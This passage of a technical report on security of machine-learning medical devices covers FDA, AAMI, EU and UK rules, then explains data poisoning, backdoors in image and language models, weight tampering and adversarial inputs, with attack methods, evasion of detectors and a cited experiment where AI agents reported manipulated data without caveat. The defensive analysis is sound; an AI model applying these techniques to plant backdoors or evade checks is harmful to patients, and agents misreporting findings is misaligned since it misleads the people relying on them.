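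FDA did not present the list as complete or as a classification of attacks, so some of this criticism is a warning about how to use it. The outcomes also belong in a manufacturer's security work, because staff often notice them first. If the X-ray service began missing four cases a day from one scanner model, the cause could be a backdoor or a change in the scanner's software, and the monitoring team would see the same drop in sensitivity either way. The threat model should list the attacks, record the outcomes as consequences to investigate, and include overfitting among the vulnerabilities.

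### AAMI's list of machine-learning threats

AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025), usually called CR515, is a 26-page report with a longer list. It began with a workshop in late 2023, where AAMI brought together cybersecurity and AI experts to agree on common terms. An example in AAMI's article on the workshop shows why these were needed. Pat Baird of Philips, co-chair of AAMI's AI committee, recalled a demonstration in which researchers changed 13 pixels in a photo of a cat and the software then identified it as a toaster. The article treats this as data poisoning, but the researchers had altered the photo given to the software, not its training data. The attack was therefore evasion, and checking the training data would not have prevented it.

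CR515 describes 15 threat types, according to Hogan Lovells, which names five groups among them:

- poisoning of training data or of the model's parameters
- evasion
- model inversion and membership inference
- manipulation of the model's predictions while it is in use
- supply-chain attacks through compromised machine-learning libraries or other third-party components

Every group involves an adversary acting on a particular asset, so these entries would fit into a threat model more easily than FDA's seven. They partly overlap with conventional security, since changing a prediction after the model has made it is ordinary tampering.

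According to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*, CR515 supplements the guidance in SW96, a full AAMI standard with specific requirements for managing security risk throughout a device's life. SW96 uses the framework of ISO 14971, the international standard for safety risk management. FDA recommends a security risk management plan and report like those described in SW96 and an older AAMI report, TIR57. Both documents also explain how the security and safety processes should connect. A manufacturer could therefore follow the SW96 process and use CR515 to identify the machine-learning threats to assess.

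FDA lists CR515 in its standards database as completely recognised, with an entry date of 22 December 2025. The public notice, FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number* (2026), took effect on 19 February. Recognition allows a manufacturer to declare conformity to the document in a submission but does not make the document compulsory.

In practice, FDA may treat recognised standards almost as requirements. Eric Henry, a compliance adviser whom Arnett interviewed for the trade magazine *24×7*, had seen the agency copy text from them into letters about deficient submissions and into inspection findings. This is one adviser's experience, but it gives manufacturers good reason to prepare an answer for each of the 15 threats.

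Henry also criticized CR515. AAMI's consensus reports go through less stringent review and approval than its standards, and he thought this one left unclear how its advice fits into established controls on software design. AAMI (2026) said its committee had chosen the shorter format because the threats were emerging so quickly. At the time of the workshop, AAMI expected a fuller technical report to replace it eventually, but Matt Williams, AAMI's vice president of standards, told Arnett in 2026 that there were no immediate plans for one. If CR515 is a list of considerations, as Henry describes it, a declaration of conformity would show that the manufacturer had considered the threats but would be little evidence that the product could withstand them.

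### The European Union

More of this is binding in the EU. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management and information security. They must protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them from working as intended, and must set out the minimum hardware, network and security measures that a hospital needs to run the software. A manufacturer selling in the EU and the US could list a firewall among those measures for its European customers, but FDA assumes a hostile network, so the manufacturer would still have to plan for the firewall failing.

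The MDR doesn't prescribe a threat modelling method either. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, explains the security requirements in MDCG 2019-16, non-binding guidance from December 2019. It covers security from design to the period after sale, but it predates the EU's AI legislation and is not a guide to attacks on learned models.

IEC 81001-5-1, an international standard for security activities over the life of health software, is useful in both the US and the EU. FDA names it as one possible framework for secure development and as a way to meet part of its testing recommendations. The standard is voluntary in both markets, though in the EU a manufacturer can cite it as evidence of the state of the art. Henry would use it as the basis for security work and, because it is not specific to AI, add CR515 where the product contains a learned model.

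The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, deals with the model itself. An AI system counts as high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the MDR requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess the device. The X-ray service would meet both conditions. The MDR normally places software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, and those classes need a notified body.

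Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security measures must address data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". FDA's draft also includes most of these, but the Act is a statute.

Article 15 also separates attacks from accidents more clearly than FDA's seven examples do. One paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, along with feedback loops in systems that keep learning, where biased outputs influence later inputs. The next paragraph covers attackers. The separation isn't perfect, because the paragraph on attackers also includes model flaws, which can exist without anyone exploiting them. But a manufacturer could use the two paragraphs to decide whether an entry such as drift belongs in the threat model, the safety file or both.

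These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. They were due to begin in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for regulated products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The amendment did not postpone the MDR's own security requirements, which already apply.

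The Act largely exempts systems already on the market when its high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The X-ray service's exemption could therefore depend on whether a yearly retraining counts as a significant change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would move medical devices to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. Article 15 would then no longer apply to them directly, and its requirements would bind manufacturers only through further rules made under the MDR. A manufacturer planning for 2028 needs to check which arrangement is in force before designing its paperwork around Article 15.

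MDCG 2025-6, which the coordination group and the EU's AI Board published in June 2025, explains how the two laws fit together. It is advice, and its dates are outdated because it came out before the Omnibus, but its explanation of the original arrangement is still helpful. Being high-risk under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher MDR class, and a manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation for both laws. The X-ray service would not need separate European threat models for the device and for its AI.

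### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of Article 15. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives, still govern devices in Great Britain. They require safe design in general terms and do not name attacks on AI. Great Britain accepts many devices that comply with EU law, so a manufacturer that has prepared for the MDR will have done much of the work needed to meet Great Britain's requirements. Northern Ireland applies the MDR.

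The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has dealt with AI security partly through advice issued with regulators in other countries. In 2021 it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which calls for good software engineering and security practices.

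## Poisoned training data and tampered models

FDA's draft, AAMI's list and Article 15 of the AI Act all cover data poisoning. The X-ray service is exposed because it retrains every year on images and labels that other people supply.

Conventional software keeps its integrity as long as nobody improperly changes it. A machine-learning product also needs images and labels that were accurate when collected, because a false label damages the product even if nobody tampers with a file. After collection, nobody may alter the data or skew its selection, and the weights in use have to be the ones that the approved training run produced.

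### Mistakes, poisoning, backdoors and tampering

An ordinary accuracy test catches only some of the problems that can damage a model's integrity.

| Problem | What happens | Example in the X-ray service | Likely result of an ordinary accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | Someone makes an honest mistake | A tired reader marks a faint collapsed lung as normal | Somewhat worse, if mistakes are common |
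| Untargeted poisoning | An attacker corrupts data to make the model worse in general | A contractor shuffles thousands of labels | Clearly worse |
| Targeted poisoning | An attacker corrupts data so that the model gets a chosen input or subject wrong | The next model misreads one particular X-ray | Almost unchanged |
| Backdoor | An attacker teaches the model to misbehave when a trigger is present | The model clears any X-ray with a certain mark in the corner | Almost unchanged, unless test images carry the mark |
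| Weight tampering | An attacker edits the finished model | An intruder alters the model file on the server | Depends on the edit |

The rows overlap, since an attacker can install a backdoor either through the data or by editing the weights.

Honest labelling mistakes also make an attacker's false labels harder to spot. Suppose the manufacturer trains on a full year of images, 730,000 in all, of which 14,600 show a collapsed lung, and the labellers get 1% of labels wrong at random. They would call 146 true cases normal and 7,154 normal X-rays collapsed, so a third of the images labelled as collapsed lungs would be wrong. A model can often tolerate random errors like these because they contain no pattern for it to learn. An attacker's false labels do follow a pattern, but someone checking them one at a time would take them for ordinary mistakes.

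### How a few examples change what the model learns

During training, the algorithm compares the model's score for an image with the label and adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. Suppose an attacker puts a small white square in the corner of some X-rays of collapsed lungs and labels them normal. At first the model gives these images high scores, so each one causes a large adjustment. The model could reduce the error by ignoring the signs of a collapsed lung, but then its errors on thousands of untampered images would rise, and further training would reverse the change. It could also learn that the square means "normal", which training would not correct because no untampered image contains the square.

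This explanation implies that a trigger will fail if the model can classify the training images without it, and *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) confirmed that. Adding a trigger to ordinary, correctly labelled images did not create a working backdoor. The attack succeeded once the researchers made those images hard to classify without the trigger. A careful reviewer could therefore find every label correct and still miss the poisoning.

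A small set of poisoned examples is enough to compromise a model partly because training repeats them. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that 250 poisoned samples, each shown three to five times, amount to 750 to 1,250 exposures. Clean images also change the model only slightly once it fits them, which may be why adding more of them does little to reduce the effect of the poisoned ones.

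A backdoored model can keep the same accuracy on clean test data because that accuracy is an average over images without the trigger. If *s* is the model's sensitivity on true cases without the trigger, *u* its sensitivity on true cases with the trigger, and *t* the share of true cases that have the trigger, overall sensitivity is (1 − *t*)*s* + *tu*. In a test set with no triggered images, *t* is zero and overall sensitivity is *s*, however low *u* is. Including triggered images may not reveal the backdoor if they are rare. For example, if *s* is 95%, the backdoor hides every triggered case, and one true case in a thousand has the trigger, overall sensitivity falls only to 94.9%, a drop too small to notice.

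### Backdoors in image models

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) put backdoors in a model that looked for 14 diseases in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Their trigger was a block of black pixels. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random positive above a random negative, where random guessing gives 0.5. With a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels, the poisoned model had an AUROC of 0.851 on clean images, compared with 0.846 for a model trained on clean data. On triggered images, the poisoned model reported the attacker's chosen disease almost every time.

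However, the trigger was in 40% of the training images, far more than one insider could add unnoticed. It was also better at adding a false disease than at hiding real ones. AUROC for the patients' true diseases fell from 0.85 to between 0.54 and 0.70, depending on when training stopped. An attacker who wanted the X-ray service to miss collapsed lungs would need the trigger to hide real disease.

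*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) describes an attack that needed a smaller share of poisoned training data. Tamang used a public set of 4,708 training X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal, added a small white square to 1% of them (about 47) and labelled those normal. Over five training runs, the resulting models classified 98.9% of pneumonia images with the square as normal. Their accuracy on clean images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% without poisoning. With 10% poisoned, accuracy on clean images dropped to 75.6%, mostly because of one very poor run that Tamang could not explain.

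These images were 28 by 28 pixels, so a 3-by-3 square covered more than 1% of each. On a full-size hospital X-ray, the same square would be a speck that might disappear when the service shrank the image for the model. The experiment is good evidence that a few dozen images can plant a backdoor in a chest X-ray classifier, but weaker evidence that this trigger would work in a hospital.

Both studies altered images as well as labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) introduced an attack that changes only labels, for example through crowd-sourced annotation. The attacker trains models on a privately poisoned copy of the data, then gives the unaltered images false labels chosen to steer the victim's training along a similar path. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.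 After they changed 1,500 of 50,000 labels, the model classified 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as deer.

The attack reduced clean accuracy from 92.6% to 89.5%, so a manufacturer that compared each year's model with the last might investigate the drop. The attack's success also depended on the trigger. It succeeded 32.4% of the time with a small patch in one corner of the image, whereas the original researchers had reported 99.9% with patches in all four corners.

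### Poisoned text and edited weights

The planned report writer would learn from text, and its foundation model would probably have learned from a lot of public web text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether larger training sets dilute poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

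The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

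Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and a radiologist would spot it at once. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from initial training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study shows that a huge dataset does not in itself protect a model, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a finished medical product.

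Medical misinformation in training data can do harm without any trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US health agency AHRQ's PSNet, describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports that poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. In a dataset the size of Souly and colleagues' largest, 0.001% would be roughly 1,500 documents of the length they used.

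Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, needed a substantial proportion of poisoned examples to make models give harmful advice. They fine-tuned several language models on answers to questions about real patients' notes, and made some of the answers deliberately harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of test patients after clean fine-tuning, but for only 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning. Recommendations of dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the vaccine-poisoned model still scored 78.9%, compared with 81.9% for the clean one. These poisoned models had seen only poisoned examples. When the researchers mixed in clean ones, the harmful advice became less frequent, and for some tasks it peaked only when about 75% of the examples were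 poisoned.

The two sets of results are probably compatible. A trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns about it. Clean data does include advice on vaccination, which the poisoned examples have to outweigh. The same reasoning may explain how Alber and colleagues succeeded with so little poisoned text, since 0.001% of a whole dataset can be a much larger share of the text on one medical topic. The manufacturer should estimate both how many documents an attacker could plant and what share of the examples on a given subject comes from one source.

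An attacker with access to the finished model can change it directly, without poisoning the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes edits to 1.1% of a language model's weights that made it repeat chosen false medical facts. The researchers tested 1,025 such facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. A short acceptance test after installation would probably not reveal such an edit.

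### Easy and hard targets

Published success rates are usually averages. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much variation they can hide in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They chose 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and tried to make a model mistake each one for each of the nine other classes. For each of the 900 combinations, they poisoned 1% of the training data, without changing any labels, and trained eight models.

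The average success rate was 78.94%. In 58.67% of the combinations the attack worked all eight times, and in 17.44% it worked less than 40% of the time. Attacks tended to succeed less often on photographs that models trained on clean data had classified more consistently during training. They succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistently classified aeroplanes, compared with 94% on the least consistently classified.

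If this carries over to X-rays, large, obvious collapsed lungs would be hard to poison and faint ones would be easy. A busy radiologist is also most likely to leave the faint cases until later if the service doesn't flag them. The manufacturer could run the same analysis on its own clean data and give the unstable cases extra review. But the predictor failed on a dataset with only 500 images per class, so it might not work for a rare condition.

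The attack also depends on assumptions that favour the attacker, who knows the clean training data, the model's design and the exact image to be misread. In the X-ray service, an attacker could target an image already in an archive, but could hardly target an X-ray that a particular patient has not yet had. A backdoor is the more serious threat here because its trigger works on images that don't exist at the time of the attack. Xu and colleagues excluded backdoors, so their results are no reason to discount the near-total success rates in the backdoor experiments. The weak point of those experiments is that the attacker must also get the trigger into a patient's X-ray.

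### Ways into the X-ray service

Abtahi and colleagues regard routine insider access as the main danger. In one of their scenarios, someone with access to a hospital's image archive adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a training set of a million. They say statistical checks cannot detect such small shares. They estimate that an attack of this type would go undetected for 6 to 12 months, but the estimate is expert judgement and the scenarios are hypothetical.

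The scenario looks harder to carry out from inside a single hospital. An average hospital in the example supplies 18,250 images a year, about 365 of which show a collapsed lung. If an insider could get 250 of those marked as normal, perhaps by altering the reports from which the manufacturer takes its labels, the hospital's rate of collapsed lungs would fall from 2% to 0.6%. A simple chart of rates by hospital would show the drop, even though the 250 images are only 0.03% of the whole dataset. An insider could instead add 250 copies of old cases marked as normal, which would leave the rate almost unchanged, so the manufacturer also needs to look for duplicates and for images that match no real examination.

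**Labelling contractors.** A contractor who labels images from every hospital can spread 250 false labels across all 40, about six each, without noticeably changing any hospital's rate. The contractor also has the training images, which the label-only attack requires. The attacker may not need to draw a mark on any X-ray, because a scanner's characteristic look could serve as the trigger. The scanner model that supplies a tenth of the images produces only about 1,460 true cases a year, so an attacker could mislabel all of them by changing 0.2% of the labels. None of the experiments above tested this kind of trigger, but it belongs in the threat model because it removes the attacker's hardest task, altering the patient's image later.

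**Public datasets.** The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that it would cost about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public list of web links to about 400 million images. Anyone who buys an expired domain on that list can change what later users download from it. Medical datasets more often come as complete files from a hospital or government agency, which prevents this attack. But an attacker can still download such a dataset, alter it and upload the altered copy elsewhere with a convincing description.

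*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) reports an experiment on AI agents that search for and analyse data on their own. The researchers offered the agents altered datasets, on subjects such as self-driving car safety, in private repositories disguised as public ones. The agent reported the false finding without any caveat in 49.56% of 450 runs and flagged the manipulation in only 6%. No model was being trained, so the experiment did not test how poisoned data affects weights, but it suggests that a manufacturer should not let an AI agent choose training data unsupervised.

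**Pretrained weights.** Clinical researchers tend to share trained models because training a large one is expensive, as *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes. A backdoor in a shared model could reach every product built on it. The company that adapts the model could also introduce a backdoor. *BAPLe* (2024) planted backdoors in medical foundation models through prompt learning, a light form of adaptation that can work with a few labelled examples per class. The backdoor still worked when the researchers moved the trigger to another part of the image.

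The X-ray service collects its images centrally, but some manufacturers use **federated training**, which leaves the images in the hospitals, mainly for privacy. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a central server combines. A dishonest hospital can falsify these changes directly, and the manufacturer has no images to inspect. The rate check above would depend on numbers that the hospital itself reports.

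### How the defences cope with hard cases

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. It works well for detecting a doctored copy of a public dataset, provided the manufacturer gets the correct hash from the original publisher through a separate channel. It does not protect against a labelling contractor who supplies false labels, because a hash, like a signature, cannot show that a label was true. If the manufacturer hashes a false label on arrival, every later check will pass.

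Provenance records fill part of this gap by documenting where each image came from, who labelled it and what happened to it afterwards. A contractor who corrupts labels through a valid account will still produce a normal record. Once someone finds a problem, though, the manufacturer can use the records to pull every label from that account instead of searching years of data. In Gyevnár and colleagues' experiment, agents that followed a provenance checklist never reported the false finding without a caveat, although they still used the altered dataset in 40% of runs. The most useful warning signs were disagreement with related datasets and simple statistical oddities, such as impossible values.

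A second radiologist who checked a random sample of 1,000 images labelled normal would find an average of only 0.35 false labels out of the contractor's 250. So the manufacturer needs a way to choose which images to check.

Outlier detection is meant to find poisoned images in the training data. Tamang tested two methods that use each training image's internal activations, the intermediate values the model computes before producing a score. Clustering splits the images under each label into two groups and flags the smaller group if it holds no more than 35% of them. Spectral analysis ranks the images by how far they lie along the direction in which that label's images vary most. On the chest X-rays, clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average.

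On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time, but clustering found none of the poisoned images and spectral analysis did little better than chance. Clustering probably failed because half the images under the target label were poisoned, so the poisoned images were no longer a minority. If a label makes up a share *q* of the data and the attacker adds poison equal to a share *p*, the poisoned fraction under that label is *p*/(*q* + *p*). In the X-ray service, only 2% of images have the label "collapsed lung", so an attacker who wanted to cause false flags would exceed the 35% limit by poisoning about 1.1% of the data. An attacker who wanted to hide cases would use the "normal" label, where 250 images are about 0.03% of the total. Tamang's lowest fraction on X-rays was about 4%.

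Clustering also raised false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 data in two of five runs, flagging 3% or more of the images. For the X-ray service, 3% would mean nearly 22,000 images to review.

Dey and Islam identified a deeper weakness in these methods, which look for false labels using a model that has already learned to fit them. They compared each image's label with the labels of the images most similar to it. The check's AUROC for finding dogs falsely labelled as cats was 0.546 when they measured similarity with the poisoned model, and 0.967 when they used a public image model that had not been trained on the labels.

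They then used a related check, which compares each image with the average for its label, to delete suspicious images before retraining the model. The attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2% for trucks, but only from 94.7% to 24.3% for dogs. A model trained on clean labels mistook about 6% of triggered dogs for cats. Relabelled images are harder to detect when the two classes look alike, and a faint collapsed lung looks much more like a normal lung than a truck looks like a deer.

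Deletion also has a clinical drawback, because it can remove genuine cases. SPECTRE, an established defence that Dey and Islam used for comparison, removed 20% of every class. In the X-ray service that would be 2,920 of the 14,600 true cases, and many of them could be the unusual ones that are most useful for training. An attacker who knows the detection method can also adapt to it. When an attacker had planned for Dey and Islam's best check, that check found only 1.4% of the false labels, while a cruder check that had performed worse in every earlier comparison found 58.5%. A manufacturer should use outlier scores to decide which labels a radiologist rechecks, rather than delete images automatically or treat a clean result as proof that the labels are correct.

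The manufacturer can keep a holdout test set from a few hospitals it trusts, have its own radiologists label it and give the contractor no access to it. This would expose untargeted poisoning. It could also expose a scanner backdoor if at least one of those hospitals uses the affected scanner model and the manufacturer reports results by scanner. Among 200 true cases, about 20 would come from that scanner model, and the poisoned AI would miss nearly all of them, whereas an unpoisoned model would miss only one. If the trigger is an artificial mark, no image in the holdout set will contain it and the backdoored model will pass.

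Robust aggregation limits the effect of extreme changes in federated training. Suppose 39 hospitals each report a change of 1 to some weight and a dishonest one reports 401. The average is 11, but the median is still 1, so a server that uses medians ignores the extreme value. Abtahi and colleagues consider such methods inadequate against a careful attacker, who can keep each change within the normal range. A hospital with an unusual scanner or unusual patients may also send extreme but honest changes, and if the server discards them, the model will get worse for that hospital's patients. Robust aggregation is still better than plain averaging, but it cannot replace checks on who may join.

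Signing the weights protects the model from tampering after training. The manufacturer signs the file with a secret key, and the service won't load any file whose signature doesn't match. This stops an intruder who edits 1.1% of the weights on a server, unless the intruder also has the key or can switch off the check. It doesn't detect a backdoor introduced through the training data, because the backdoor is already in the weights when the manufacturer signs them.

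The foundation model for the report writer is harder still to check, because the manufacturer would probably get a correctly signed file and no training data. The manufacturer would have to look for a backdoor in the model's weights or behaviour without knowing the trigger. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned fine-tuning left unusually large values in the weights they had trained, but they had clean versions for comparison. TrojAI, a US government research programme, worked on detecting backdoors in finished models and later added work on removing them. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still describes both detection and removal as difficult and recommends defences at every stage of the supply chain.

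## Adversarial inputs to image and signal models

An attacker who cannot change the locked X-ray model can still alter its input images. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters inputs to make a trained model give wrong outputs, and these altered inputs are called adversarial inputs.

### A small change that raises the loss

The exact definition uses the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Let x be an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L(θ, x, y) the loss. An adversarial input is x + δ, where δ is a set of pixel changes that raises the loss enough to make the output wrong, while no pixel changes by more than a small limit ε:

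L(θ, x + δ, y) > L(θ, x, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The definition uses the same label y on both sides, so it assumes that the altered image shows the same condition as the original. Researchers keep ε small to make that assumption safe.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a formula that finds such a change in one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

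The gradient, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1. The attacker brightens a pixel by ε if brightening it raises the loss, and darkens it by ε if darkening does. Training uses much the same calculation, but adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit.

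A linear model shows how changes this small can matter. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If there are n pixels and the average absolute weight is m, the attack moves the score by εmn. Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Let the average absolute weight be 0.01 and ε be 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The score moves by

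50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97

Suppose the model gave a true collapsed lung a probability of 0.80 before the attack. A score s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so the original score was about 1.39. The attack lowers it to −0.58, a probability of about 0.36. The service would no longer flag the case if its threshold were 0.5, but still would if the threshold were 0.3, so knowing the threshold helps an attacker.

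Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the pixels that raise it nearly cancel those that lower it. If every weight had an absolute value of 0.01, the typical movement would grow with the square root of the number of pixels and come to about 0.009, leaving the probability at 0.80. A manufacturer that has shown its model copes with grainy images has therefore learned little about whether the model can cope with an attacker.

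Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave largely linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the networks were not linear between an image and its adversarial version, and were less linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. The arithmetic above is still correct for a linear model and shows that even a simple model can be vulnerable, but it poorly predicts how far a real X-ray model's score would move.

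### What the attacker has to work with

An attacker with a copy of the model, known as white-box access, can calculate the gradient directly. In black-box access, the attacker sees only the outputs. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, use "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as the type of model.

An attacker without the model's weights can send the service many versions of an image and keep the changes that lower the score. This is harder if the service returns only a flag, since most small changes won't alter the flag. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and send the resulting image to the real service. Such attacks often transfer because models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, point out that medical developers mostly adapt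 a few well-known public designs, which makes a good substitute easier to build.

Attacks can also be divided into digital ones, which alter the file after the scanner has made it, and physical ones, which alter what the scanner or camera records. Finlayson and colleagues describe an eye doctor who fixes a specially designed patch to a camera lens so that another company's software classifies every patient as diseased. The limit ε does not apply to a patch, which can change a small area by any amount. A physical attack on a chest X-ray might use an object laid on the detector, which a radiologist would have a fair chance of noticing.

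### Evidence from medical models

An early experiment by Finlayson and colleagues resembles the worked example. They trained a model to find collapsed lungs in a public set of chest X-rays, then attacked it with PGD and with patches pasted into the images. For the substitute attacks, they used a separately trained model of the same design.

| Test images | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.9% | 0.937 |
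| Small changes, attacker holds the model | 0% | 0.000 |
| Small changes, made with a substitute | 15.1% | 0.014 |
| Adversarial patch, attacker holds the model | 0% | 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, made with a substitute | 9.7% | 0.004 |
| Patch made from an ordinary X-ray | 92.1% | 0.539 |

The ordinary patch left accuracy high but brought AUROC close to 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. Accuracy can mislead when most images are normal. In the X-ray service, a model that labelled every image normal would be 98% accurate but would detect no collapsed lungs.

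The same problem affects another much-cited result. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) reduced a collapsed-lung model's accuracy from 94% to 0% with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. But the model's AUROC on unaltered images was only 0.61, so it could barely detect the condition. Changes of at most 0.3/255 also reduced accuracy to 0.56%. Saving the image in 8-bit form would round those smaller changes away, so this version of the attack would work only for someone who could feed unrounded pixel values directly into the model.

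**Radiology.** In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) attacked three newer research models that look for many chest diseases at once. Their own method redraws the X-ray with an image generator and adjusts the generator's text input until the classifier fails. It penalises visible differences but does not limit the change to each pixel. AUROC fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. A clinician who compared the altered images with the originals gave both the same reading in 73.8% of cases, and in 95.9% of cases in a simpler test with one disease.

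Only one clinician took part, so the percentages are rough. The comparison with older attacks also looks unreliable. In the one-disease test, PGD lowered one model's AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas Finlayson and colleagues had reduced their model's to zero. Pal and colleagues may not have run the older attacks at full strength, in which case their results do not show that redrawing is more powerful. For other kinds of scan, the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives accuracies under attack of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI, with ε at 0.004, or about one brightness step.

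**Pathology.** PGD needs a separate calculation for each patient's image, and a patch can be reused but covers part of the picture. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one fixed pattern that works on nearly any microscope image of tissue. Calculating it took about 13 minutes, using 900 images and one foundation model. The pattern reduced that model's accuracy in sorting tissue into nine types from 97.4% to 12.3%. It also reduced the accuracy of two other models that were not used to make it, one from 97.2% to 25.5% and the other from 96.4% to 48.7%. Random noise of the same strength had a negligible effect, as the linear example would suggest.

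A fixed pattern is more worrying for a hospital than an attack on one image, because malicious software could add it to every scan without knowing anything about the model or the patient. However, Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 20 brightness steps, 20 times the limit that Ma and colleagues used, and reported no test of whether pathologists would notice them. They conclude that even FDA-regulated products are vulnerable to this attack, but they tested only publicly available research models on a sorting task.

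Heart recordings (ECGs) seem more resistant to universal attacks, which add the same pattern to every recording. Jia and Liao (2025) report in *SCAR* that changes limited to about 10 microvolts did not produce an effective universal attack, because heartbeats vary so much from person to person. Attacks on individual recordings have worked. In an experiment described in the literature review *Deep Learning for Detecting and Locating Myocardial Infarction by Electrocardiogram*, small changes made a highly accurate model mistake a normal rhythm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

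**Ultrasound.** *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on attackers who can only send queries. Dietrich and McShannon attacked a model that outlines lumps in the thyroid gland and measured how well its outlines overlapped with a radiologist's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 500 queries per image, an attack that imitated ultrasound's natural speckle reduced the average overlap from 0.76 to 0.47. A general-purpose attack with the same number of queries reduced it only to 0.75, so tailoring the attack to ultrasound made it far more effective.

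Dietrich and McShannon gave their attacker the radiologist's outline, which a real attacker would rarely have. They tested 31 lumps and did not ask clinicians whether the altered images looked normal. For the X-ray service, 500 queries would be a quarter of a day's traffic from all 40 hospitals, and the manufacturer could easily notice them if they came from one account.

### Borderline cases

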